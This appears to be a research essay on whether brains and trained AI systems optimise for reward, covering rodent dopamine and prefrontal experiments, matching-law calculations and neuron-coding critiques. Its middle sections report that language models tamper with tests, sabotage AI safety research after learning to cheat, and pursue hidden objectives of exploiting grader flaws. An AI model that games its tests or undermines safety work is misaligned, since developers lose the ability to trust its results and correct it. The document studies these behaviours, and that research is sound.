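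The researchers gave cells in the orbitofrontal cortex a protein that, when light shines on it, blocks the strengthening of synapses. They switched on the light for three seconds after every choice in 30 training sessions. The five mice with the protein learned more slowly than five control mice to use recent rewards. The same treatment had no detectable effect on the choices of five other mice that the researchers had already trained to a high standard.

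The trained mice still needed activity in this region. When Hattori and colleagues silenced it in six mice on about 13 per cent of trials, past rewards had almost no influence on which spout the mice chose. The mice relied instead on a preference for one side, but largely recovered on the following trials. So mice seem to need synaptic change in this region while they are learning how to use rewards, but only activity there once they have learned.

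This fits the theory well, but the evidence has gaps. The protein blocks only one kind of synaptic change, so other kinds, or synapses elsewhere in the brain, could still have stored the latest values. With only five trained mice, the experiment could also have missed a small effect. The researchers did not manipulate dopamine, so they can't show that it drove the slow learning.

As with the baited levers, a neglected spout became more likely to hold water. Artificial networks trained on the same task learned to alternate between the spouts to take advantage of this, but the mice didn't, though they too had learned how to learn from reward.

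In *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice*, Miller, Botvinick and colleagues (2022) argue instead that rats use the region's value signals to update what they have learned. That could explain why silencing the region made past rewards matter less. But Hattori and colleagues also saw an effect when they silenced it only just before a choice, which suggests that the choice itself depended on it.

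### When a reward is a reason to leave

In a 2026 preprint (*Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*), Sun, Comrie and colleagues recorded from the medial prefrontal cortex of four rats as they learned a new rule about food. The rats foraged in three patches, each with two food ports. If a rat went back and forth within a patch, the chance of food there fell, and it recovered only when the rat visited another patch.

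At first, the rats usually stayed in a patch until the food ran out. After several days they often left straight after being fed, and sometimes visited a poorer patch just once so that the better one could recover. Early on, finding food shifted activity in the prefrontal cortex towards staying. Later, the activity moved towards leaving whether or not the rat had just found food.

Under a rule that simply strengthened whatever came before food, the rats would have learned to stay. They had learned what food in one patch indicated about their chances of finding it elsewhere. Sun and colleagues did not examine synapses, so the study shows that the network's activity changed with learning, but not how.

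Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024), in *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, separated a reward's role as information from its effect on dopamine. Their 18 mice chose left or right, and each choice usually led to a different water port, one upper and one lower. In some blocks the upper port gave water 80 per cent of the time and the lower one 20 per cent, in others the reverse, and in the rest both gave water equally often. After a mouse had found water at one port, its dopamine response was lower if it reached the other port on the next trial. The mice seemed to infer that water at one port made water at the other less likely.

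The rewards strongly influenced the mice's later choices. But when Blanco-Pozo and colleagues activated or inhibited dopamine cells as the mice learned the outcome, later choices did not change. They reproduced this with a model in which the cortex learns to predict what it will observe next, and so infers which port is currently good. Dopamine separately trains the basal ganglia to choose the right action in each case. In a trained mouse, the water then acts as evidence about which port is good.

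This result counts against one version of the theory, in which dopamine itself carries information about recent rewards to the prefrontal network. If it did, extra dopamine should have changed the next choice. The result is consistent with another version, in which the taste of the water could provide that information. In an older experiment with two levers, adding or blocking dopamine did shift animals' choices, so dopamine's effect may depend on the task or on how thoroughly the animal has learned it.

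### Tracking the task or seeking the signal

A network can adapt quickly to reward without pursuing the reward signal. Training uses the signal to adjust the network's connections and also feeds it to the network as an input. Once the connections are frozen, the signal is only an input, which the network may use as evidence about which option is good.

Suppose a lamp had always lit up above the good lever during training. gwern notes that a network with this kind of information would learn to use it. The network could press whichever lever was lit and ignore its reward input. If an experimenter made the unlit lever send a false "pellet" signal, it would still press the lit one. REINFORCE would have trained this network using only reward, and the network would earn the maximum reward, but it would not pursue the reward signal.

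Without the lamp, the false signal would lead the network to the wrong lever, and the network would have no other way of finding the good one. This mistake wouldn't show that the network's goal is the signal itself, just as following a faulty compass doesn't show that a hiker's goal is to make the needle point north.

### What gwern's objection does to Turner's claim

Turner's claim now covers only model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE, but gwern objects that even these can train a system that plans. Evolution doesn't plan either, but it produced people who can plan how to win a game of Go. Conversely, a system that plans can train a habit that takes little computation, so that it has to plan less.

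gwern is right that we can't infer what a trained system does from the form of the rule that trained it. That removes one reason for confidence that policy-gradient training is safe from reward-seeking. But the swapped levers don't show that such training usually produces a reward-seeker, and they don't produce one by Turner's definition, which requires an agent that prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. At most, the recurrent network chooses by expected reward. A weaker form of Turner's claim therefore survives, which is that training a system by reward does not necessarily make it seek reward.

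gwern thinks the outcome depends on details such as the variety of the training data and the amount of computation. If so, researchers have to examine particular systems.

### Do language models represent reward?

Large language models meet some of the conditions for meta-learning. They train on many related tasks, and the text they are processing can serve as a memory of what has happened so far. But in ordinary reinforcement learning, a program or another model grades the answer, and the grade adjusts the model's connections without appearing in the text the model reads. The model would have to infer its likely score from other evidence, such as the results of a test it has run.

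In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for such estimates inside language models. They trained a small separate network, called a probe, to predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer would be correct. The probe did about as well with less than 1 per cent of the model's units as with all of them. They call the units in this small subset "value neurons". Using a similar method, they also found "dopamine neurons", whose activity reflects how much each paragraph of reasoning changes the chance of success. In their examples, the activity of such a unit peaked when the model made unexpected progress and dipped when it made a logical error.

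To see whether the model uses the value neurons, the researchers switched off the top 1 per cent of them in one layer at a time. On a set of mathematics problems, the model's accuracy fell from 75.2 per cent to an average of 20.3 per cent across four layers. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen units left accuracy at 74.6 per cent. The researchers also tested recall of facts with the value neurons in one layer switched off, and it hardly changed.

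Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. The units they chose may overlap with units that are unusually active for other reasons, and switching those off could damage reasoning even if they have nothing to do with reward. The comparison with the brain is also loose, because dopamine changes synapses and nobody has shown that these units drive any learning in the model.

A more basic problem is that the correct answer was also the rewarded one, so a unit that tracks whether an answer is probably right would look the same as one that tracks whether it will probably score well. To separate them, researchers could train a model with a grader that rewards a particular kind of wrong answer. If the units then followed the score even for answers the model could still identify as wrong, they would be representing reward. But a model can represent its likely score without trying to raise it.

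### Exploiting a flawed score

Developers have reported models that tamper with the tests meant to check their work, or look for the answers instead of solving the problem. This behaviour, often called *reward hacking*, shows that training has produced a way to earn a high score without doing the task, but it doesn't show what goal the model pursues.

Suppose a model learns to make its program stop early and report success, so that the tests never run. This could be a habit that reward has strengthened, but the model might also be trying to make the tests pass because it takes that to be the task, or it might want the highest score it can get, whatever the score measures. If the developers tell the model that the grader now gives full marks for honestly admitting failure, a model that wants the score should admit failure if it believes them, while a model acting from habit should keep stopping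 the program early.

In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic published *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, a study of how such behaviour spreads. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to do harmful things that the training had not rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and trying to sabotage research on AI safety.

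A simple desire for high scores doesn't explain this, since sabotage earned no score. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. The same kind of rewarded behaviour therefore led to different conduct elsewhere, which fits Turner's view that what a learner comes to pursue depends on the thoughts that reward strengthens, and not on reward alone. However, the researchers had deliberately taught the model about cheating and chosen tasks that allowed it, so the study doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training.

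Another 2025 study from Anthropic, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, came closer to producing a model that aims at a score. Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model documents describing flaws in the systems that rate AI answers, then trained it to exploit some of those flaws. The model also exploited flaws it had only read about. Habit can't explain this, because reward had never strengthened those particular behaviours. The model was acting on its beliefs about which answers the systems would rate highly.

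That is good evidence that a language model can choose its answers by the score it expects them to get. But the researchers set out to build such a model, so their result doesn't show that ordinary training produces one. The model also exploited the flaws when nobody was rating its conversations, so it may have been aiming to give the kind of answer that raters like rather than to receive the rating.

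### Where the comparison with brains breaks down

An animal's reward signal arises inside its brain, and the mice with the dopamine lever could trigger it directly. A language model's score usually comes from a separate program, and there may be no score once the finished model is in use. Pursuing the signal could then mean doing whatever the model predicts would score well, or trying to control the program that computes the score.

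Brains also never stop learning, so a mouse that triggers its reward signal by accident becomes more likely to do it again. A model with frozen connections starts each new conversation unchanged, even if it found a way to raise its score in the last one. It would become more likely to repeat that method only if it kept a record of it or its developers used that conversation in further training. This difference is smaller for systems that developers keep training while people use them.

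A model with frozen connections is also easier to test than a mouse's brain, which researchers can't return to its state before the first press. They can put the model in the same situation a thousand times and change one detail.

Animals also differ from language models in that several systems compete to control their behaviour. The pigeons, for example, lost grain because of an inherited response. Reinforcement learning usually adjusts a language model's connections using one overall score, and the model has no obvious counterpart to a separate system whose responses were fixed by evolution. But a single network can contain conflicting tendencies, so a model that sometimes seeks a high score may not do so consistently.

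Before they receive any reward, language models also learn from a vast amount of human writing, including descriptions of reward, of cheating and of machines that pursue only a high score. A model may therefore have learned how to exploit a grader before it is ever trained with one, whereas a rat has to learn what a lever does by pressing it or watching another rat.

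## What would a theory have to predict to show that a brain optimises for reward?

The claim that brains optimise for reward is testable only if its supporters say beforehand which results would count against it. Since any behaviour is optimal for some reward, they have to settle five things before the experiment starts:

- *The reward.* It could be the pellet, the brain's evaluation of the pellet or the number in a model. If it is the evaluation, someone has to measure it in a separate task. The theory must also say how rewards combine. Fox and Loewenstein note that a learner can improve its policy by judging how well a whole sequence of actions went, even if that judgement isn't a sum of separate rewards.
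- *The time horizon.* An animal might be after the next pellet, or the total for the session, or a discounted sum with a particular γ.
- *The state.* The theory must say what the rat remembers, because that affects the most it can earn.
- *The limits.* These include how much information the animal can use and how many trials it gets. An estimate of capacity from the same choices that the theory is meant to explain doesn't count.
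- *The sense of "optimises".* The four senses make different predictions, and a result that refutes one may have no bearing on another.

Anything left open becomes a way out, because someone can afterwards call a rat that earns too few pellets impatient, forgetful or full.

### Results that would refute each sense

| Sense | Prediction | Result that would refute it | Rival that predicts this result |
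|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the reward gradient | Animals that start with a poor split of choices drift, on average, towards a better one, even when their choices affect later payoffs | They drift from a good split to a poorer one | A covariance rule, which moves choices towards matching |
| Earns the maximum | Animals that start with different habits all settle on the best policy that their memory allows | Some settle on a worse policy although they have had enough trials to learn the better one | Learning by repetition, which preserves an early habit |
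| Chooses by expected reward | An animal that learns elsewhere that an outcome has become worse changes its very next choice | It changes its choice only after trying the action again | Stored action values |
| Pursues the signal | An animal that knows what both options bring prefers the reward signal without food to food without the signal | It prefers the food | Learned goals, where past reward has made the animal want food itself |

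The rival account in the second row is older than reinforcement learning theory. *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice* traces it to Thorndike's "law of exercise", which holds that performing an action makes it more likely to be repeated, even if no reward follows.

The third row is outcome devaluation in general form, and the fourth is the strict test that the self-stimulation experiments fell short of.

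A test is most useful when rival theories predict changes in opposite directions, because even a small effect can then distinguish them. The laser experiment in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* was such a test.

### Two levers, worked through

One of the schedules from the discussion of matching can test the first two rows. Before each trial, if lever A is empty, the feeder loads it with a pellet with probability 0.1, and the pellet stays there until the rat presses A. Lever B delivers a pellet on 20 per cent of presses.

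Suppose the rat presses A on a random fraction p of trials, and let u be the chance that A holds a pellet when the rat chooses. Either the feeder has just loaded it, or a pellet is left over from the previous trial because the rat pressed B. So

u = 0.1 + 0.9(1 − p)u

which gives u = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9p). The rat's average number of pellets per trial is

J(p) = pu + 0.2(1 − p)

Under the matching law, both levers return the same amount per press, so u = 0.2. That happens at p = 0.44, and the rat earns 0.200 pellets a trial.

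The slope of J is u² − 0.2, which is zero when u = √0.2 ≈ 0.447, at p = 0.14. The rat then earns 0.234, the most it can earn with any fixed random mixture.

A rat that counts trials can do better. If it presses A on every nth trial, the feeder has had n chances to load the lever, so A holds a pellet with probability 1 − 0.9ⁿ. The rat earns

[1 − 0.9ⁿ + 0.2(n − 1)] / n

This is highest at n = 8, where it comes to 0.246.

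Even a rat that counts trials perfectly may not wait until the eighth to press A, because how long it waits depends on its time horizon. Three trials after the last visit, A holds a pellet with probability 0.27, which beats B's 0.2. A rat that cares only about the next pellet therefore presses A every third trial. It gets fewer pellets overall, because a pellet in A stays there until collected, and the rat could have gone on collecting from B in the meantime.

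| Policy | Share of presses on A | Pellets per trial |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | 44% | 0.200 |
| Counting, for the next pellet only | 33% | 0.224 |
| Best random mixture | 14% | 0.234 |
| Counting, for the long-run average | 12.5% | 0.246 |

An experimenter could use a row of lamps to count for the rat, lighting one more on each trial since it last pressed A. A rat that maximises its chance of getting a pellet on the next press should go to A at the third lamp, one with a discount factor of 0.9 at the sixth, and one that maximises its long-run average reward at the eighth. The lamps would also test Sakai and Fukai's explanation of matching, since rats that match only because their representation of the state leaves something out should stop matching once they learn to use the lamps.

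### How many trials would the rat need?

A rat that earns 0.200 instead of 0.234 loses about one pellet in seven, but it would have trouble noticing. Suppose it tries each policy for n trials and compares the averages. If we treat the outcomes as independent, the variance of the difference is

(0.200 × 0.800 + 0.234 × 0.766) / n = 0.339 / n

The rat would need about 1,200 choices under each policy for the true difference of 0.034 to equal two standard errors. Even then, the observed difference would reach two standard errors only about half the time.

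The misleading comparison, between the two levers' yields per press, takes far fewer trials. At the best mixture, a press on A yields food 45 per cent of the time and a press on B 20 per cent. That gap reaches two standard errors after about 130 trials, of which only about 18 are presses on A. So the rat can learn in 130 trials that A yields more per press, which tempts it towards matching, but it needs 2,400 to learn that pressing A more often reduces the food it gets.

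Many experiments are too short for an animal to learn whether another policy would earn more reward. Its behaviour can look settled long before it has enough evidence to tell. Rajagopalan and colleagues changed the odds of reward for their flies every 80 trials, and the flies settled on a new split between the options within 15 to 20 trials.

A shortfall on this schedule may therefore reflect weak feedback rather than a learning rule that optimises the wrong quantity. To separate the two, the experimenter could use forced choices to start some rats at 14 per cent and others at 44, then let them choose freely. If the rats follow a covariance rule, the first group should rise to 44 per cent and the second should stay there. If they follow the reward gradient, the first group should, on average, stay near 14 per cent and the second should fall towards it. Averaging over many rats would show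 the direction even if each rat learned too slowly and unevenly to show it alone.

The group that starts at 44 per cent is more informative. Random errors push choices towards an even split, so they will also move rats up from 14 per cent, but they can't move rats down from 44. On a different schedule, two of Herrnstein's pigeons drifted from a good split to a poorer one. This is evidence against the first row of the table, though it comes from only two birds.

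### Rewarding a neuron directly

Even a clear drift towards matching wouldn't show what happens at the synapses. According to *Synaptic theory of Replicator-like melioration*, once a covariance rule settles, it produces matching whatever the architecture of the decision-making network. In *Operant matching is a generic outcome of synaptic plasticity*, Loewenstein and Seung therefore proposed making reward depend directly on fluctuations in neural activity, as well as on the animal's choices.

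Here is how this could work with levers A and B. Suppose an experimenter records a neuron that helps to produce presses on A. It fires one unit more when the rat presses A than when it presses B, and on every trial random noise adds or removes one unit, independently of the choice. The experimenter raises the chance of a pellet by a small amount e when the noise is positive and lowers it by e when the noise is negative. The covariance between reward R and the neuron's activity N is now

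Cov(R, N) = p(1 − p)(R_A − R_B) + e

where R_A and R_B are the average returns from the two levers. With e = 0.01, a change of one percentage point in the odds, the covariance is still positive at matching, so the rule goes on strengthening the neuron's synapses. The rat presses A more and more until A pays enough less than B to cancel the extra term. That happens at 59 per cent, where the rat earns only 0.176 pellets a trial.

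A learner that stores a value for each lever should not shift its choices, because the added and withheld pellets are spread equally over both levers and cancel out. A learner that follows the full reward gradient also has no reason to shift, because a general rise in the neuron's firing brings no extra pellets as long as the experimenter judges the noise against the neuron's own recent average. Using a neuron that favours B instead would be a good control, since a covariance rule should then shift the rat's choices the other way.

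The test depends on natural noise. *Choice-correlated activity fluctuations underlie learning of neuronal category representation* points out that the covariance between reward and neural activity is zero if either never varies, and then such a rule doesn't raise expected reward at all. The hard part would be finding neurons that affect the choice strongly enough. If thousands of cells contribute to each press, strengthening the inputs to one may have no detectable effect.

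### Dopamine for a pattern of brain activity

Athalye, Santos and colleagues (2018) ran the nearest experiment so far, reported in *Evidence for a neural law of effect*. They recorded from the motor cortex of mice and arbitrarily picked two groups of two to four neurons. Every half second, a computer compared the activity of the two groups and played one of seven tones. The tone was lowest when the first group was unusually active and the second unusually quiet, and highest in the opposite case. The two extremes were equally rare in spontaneous activity. Only the pattern for the lowest tone triggered a laser that stimulated dopamine cells in the ventral tegmental area for two seconds.

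Ten mice had dopamine cells that responded to the light, and six control mice did not. Over four daily sessions, the first group came to produce the chosen pattern more often than chance, which was estimated from a new recording of spontaneous activity each day. The control mice never exceeded chance. In the mice that learned best, the neurons that controlled the tone also became more coordinated with each other, while other neurons recorded at the same time did not.

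Five of the ten mice individually came to prefer the chosen pattern to its opposite. The other five, as a group, produced the chosen pattern more often, but their preference for it over the opposite did not increase.

Athalye and colleagues found no sign that the mice had learned a particular overt movement, though they concede that very subtle movements are hard to rule out. The stimulation was on the opposite side of the brain from the recorded cells and did not visibly change their average firing, so it probably didn't drive the pattern directly.

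This shows that dopamine can strengthen an arbitrary pattern of brain activity, which any three-factor rule requires. It doesn't distinguish a covariance rule from the alternatives, because the mice could get more stimulation by producing the pattern more often. A mouse that sought the stimulation and had worked out that low tones came before it would have done the same. Loewenstein and Seung's test would need the same equipment, a choice between levers, and a threshold that moves with the neuron's average activity so that the mouse can't increase the stimulation it gets.

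Other experiments, like Tang and colleagues' with freely moving mice, have instead paired dopamine stimulation with chosen movements. *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine* describes one in which those movements stayed more common even after the stimulation stopped. But a movement involves many neurons, so that design can't show which activity the dopamine strengthened.

The equipment is improving. *A Bidirectional Neural Interface With Direct On-Device Neuromorphic Decoding for Closed-Loop Optogenetics* presents a wireless device that reads motor cortex activity and triggers stimulation of the same dopamine area. Its designers have tested it only in anaesthetised rats, as a proof of concept, and have not yet used it to train an animal.

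### Neurons that seem to encode value

Many researchers have looked for evidence of reward-driven choice in single neurons. They usually fit a Q-learning model to an animal's choices, calculate the value the model assigns to each action on each trial, and look for neurons whose firing follows the value of exactly one action. Using this method, several prominent studies reported that 10 to 40 per cent of neurons in the striatum were "action-value neurons".

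In *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein applied the method to neurons that could not have encoded the values, because the values came from simulated sessions unrelated to the recordings.

| Neurons tested | Share labelled as action-value neurons |
|---|---|
| Simulated, and really encoding an action value | 42% |
| Simulated, with firing that drifts at random | 42% |
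| Motor cortex of a monkey in an unrelated experiment | 36% |
| Auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats | 23% |
| Basal ganglia of rats, compared with unrelated values | 43% |

If the trials were independent, a little under 10 per cent of neurons should pass the test by chance. But learned values change slowly, and so does the firing of many neurons. Two slow trends often rise or fall together by accident, as the price of bread and a child's height may over ten years. The test counts several hundred trials as several hundred independent pieces of evidence, but a slow drift supplies only a handful. Recording more trials doesn't help, and for randomly drifting neurons it makes false positives more likely, because weaker correlations then count as significant.

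A second problem would remain even if firing never drifted. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated a REINFORCE learner that stored no action values, with neurons that encoded only its probability of choosing each action. The method labelled 38 per cent of these as action-value neurons. The probability of choosing left goes up with the apparent value of left and down with that of right, so the neurons should correlate with both. But because firing is noisy, often only one correlation is statistically significant, and the neuron appears to encode a single value.

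One remedy is to test whether a neuron's activity follows the action values from its own session better than those from other sessions. When Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein applied this test to earlier recordings of 214 neurons in the basal ganglia of rats, the share of neurons that appeared to encode action values fell from 32 per cent to 3.6 per cent. But in simulations, the test found only 29 per cent of the neurons that did encode an action value.

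A proposed experiment addresses the second problem. The animal learns four clearly marked situations with different odds of reward for each action, and the experimenter presents them in random order so that the odds no longer change slowly. A neuron counts as encoding action value only if it responds to both the difference between the two actions' odds and their sum. A neuron that encodes the probability of choosing an action should respond to the difference but not the sum. In simulations, 32 per cent of action-value neurons passed this test, compared with 5 per cent of neurons that encoded choice probability and 0.2 per cent of neurons whose activity drifted.

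Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein argue only that the evidence didn't establish action values in the striatum, not that the striatum lacks them. Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, have since defended the idea that brains represent them. More recently, *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* reported, from recordings of 5,109 units in eight mice, that stimulating dopamine cells was enough to create such representations in some striatal neurons. The values again came from a Q-learning model, so how much this finding adds depends on how well the analysis rules out slow drift and choice probability.

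Even conclusive evidence of an action-value neuron would only help determine which learning rule the brain uses, not whether it optimises in any of the four senses.

### Steering people with a schedule

Researchers usually compare learning models by how well they fit choices people have already made. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) launched a contest that instead tested whether anyone could use a model to steer people's choices. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, 2025) reports the outcome.

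Participants made 100 choices between two options and tried to collect as many rewards as possible. Each option had exactly 25 rewards, but the participants didn't know this. Teams competed to make people favour one option by deciding when the rewards would be available. Some teams used mathematical models of learning and others relied on psychological principles. In one track, teams had to fix the whole schedule in advance, and in the other, the schedule could respond to each person's choices, as *Behind RaCaS* explains. The organisers recruited 3,521 people online and assigned each to a single algorithm.

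The best schedule of rewards for steering people's choices depends on how they learn. If people mainly repeat what they did first, a team that wants them to choose left should put all 25 rewards for left at the start and save the rewards for right until the end, when the habit has formed. If people instead track recent rewards with a fixed learning step of 0.1, the team should spread out the rewards for left. With all of them at the start, 25 rewarded choices would raise the value of left from 0 to 0.93, but ten unrewarded choices would then lower it to 0.32, and people would begin to try right. A team with the wrong theory will therefore tend to steer people badly, even if its model fits old data well.

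Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* reports that the winning schedule came from a quantitative model called CATIE (contingent average, trend, inertia and exploration). The model assumes that people sometimes repeat their last choice and at other times follow a trend, explore, or recall what happened after similar recent events. Marx, in *Modeling Human Behavior with Math*, adds that this schedule did better than those based on Q-learning or on psychological intuition.

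*Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* recommends such contests as an alternative to comparing models by statistical fit. Their advantage is that a schedule has to work on people its designers have never seen, whereas a flexible model can fit past choices by adjusting its parameters afterwards. The contests still don't compare theories cleanly, because a good model with a poorly designed schedule could lose to a worse model with a better-designed one. A model can also help steer people's choices well without describing how their brains work.

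*Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* describes RaCaS, an algorithm that adapts to each person and can steer their choices through something other than the amount of reward. It gave people who chose the favoured side a regular sequence of rewards, with gaps that gradually lengthened from one trial to four. Choosing the other side at first brought no reward and interrupted the sequence. RaCaS's designers attribute its success to people's attraction to patterns, but a person who wanted only reward might also stay with a sequence that seemed predictable.

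Because both sides had equal rewards, the contest couldn't show whether people would follow a schedule even if it meant earning fewer rewards. The organisers could test this by giving the favoured side fewer rewards, say 20 in every 100 trials against 30 on the other. If a schedule built from CATIE still drew most choices to the side with fewer rewards, people would be giving up reward as the model had predicted. The contest would need more than 100 trials, because distinguishing a 30 per cent chance of reward from a 20 per cent chance takes about 150 choices of each option, by the same calculation as for the levers. In a short contest, even someone who cared only about the total might not notice the difference soon enough to act on it.
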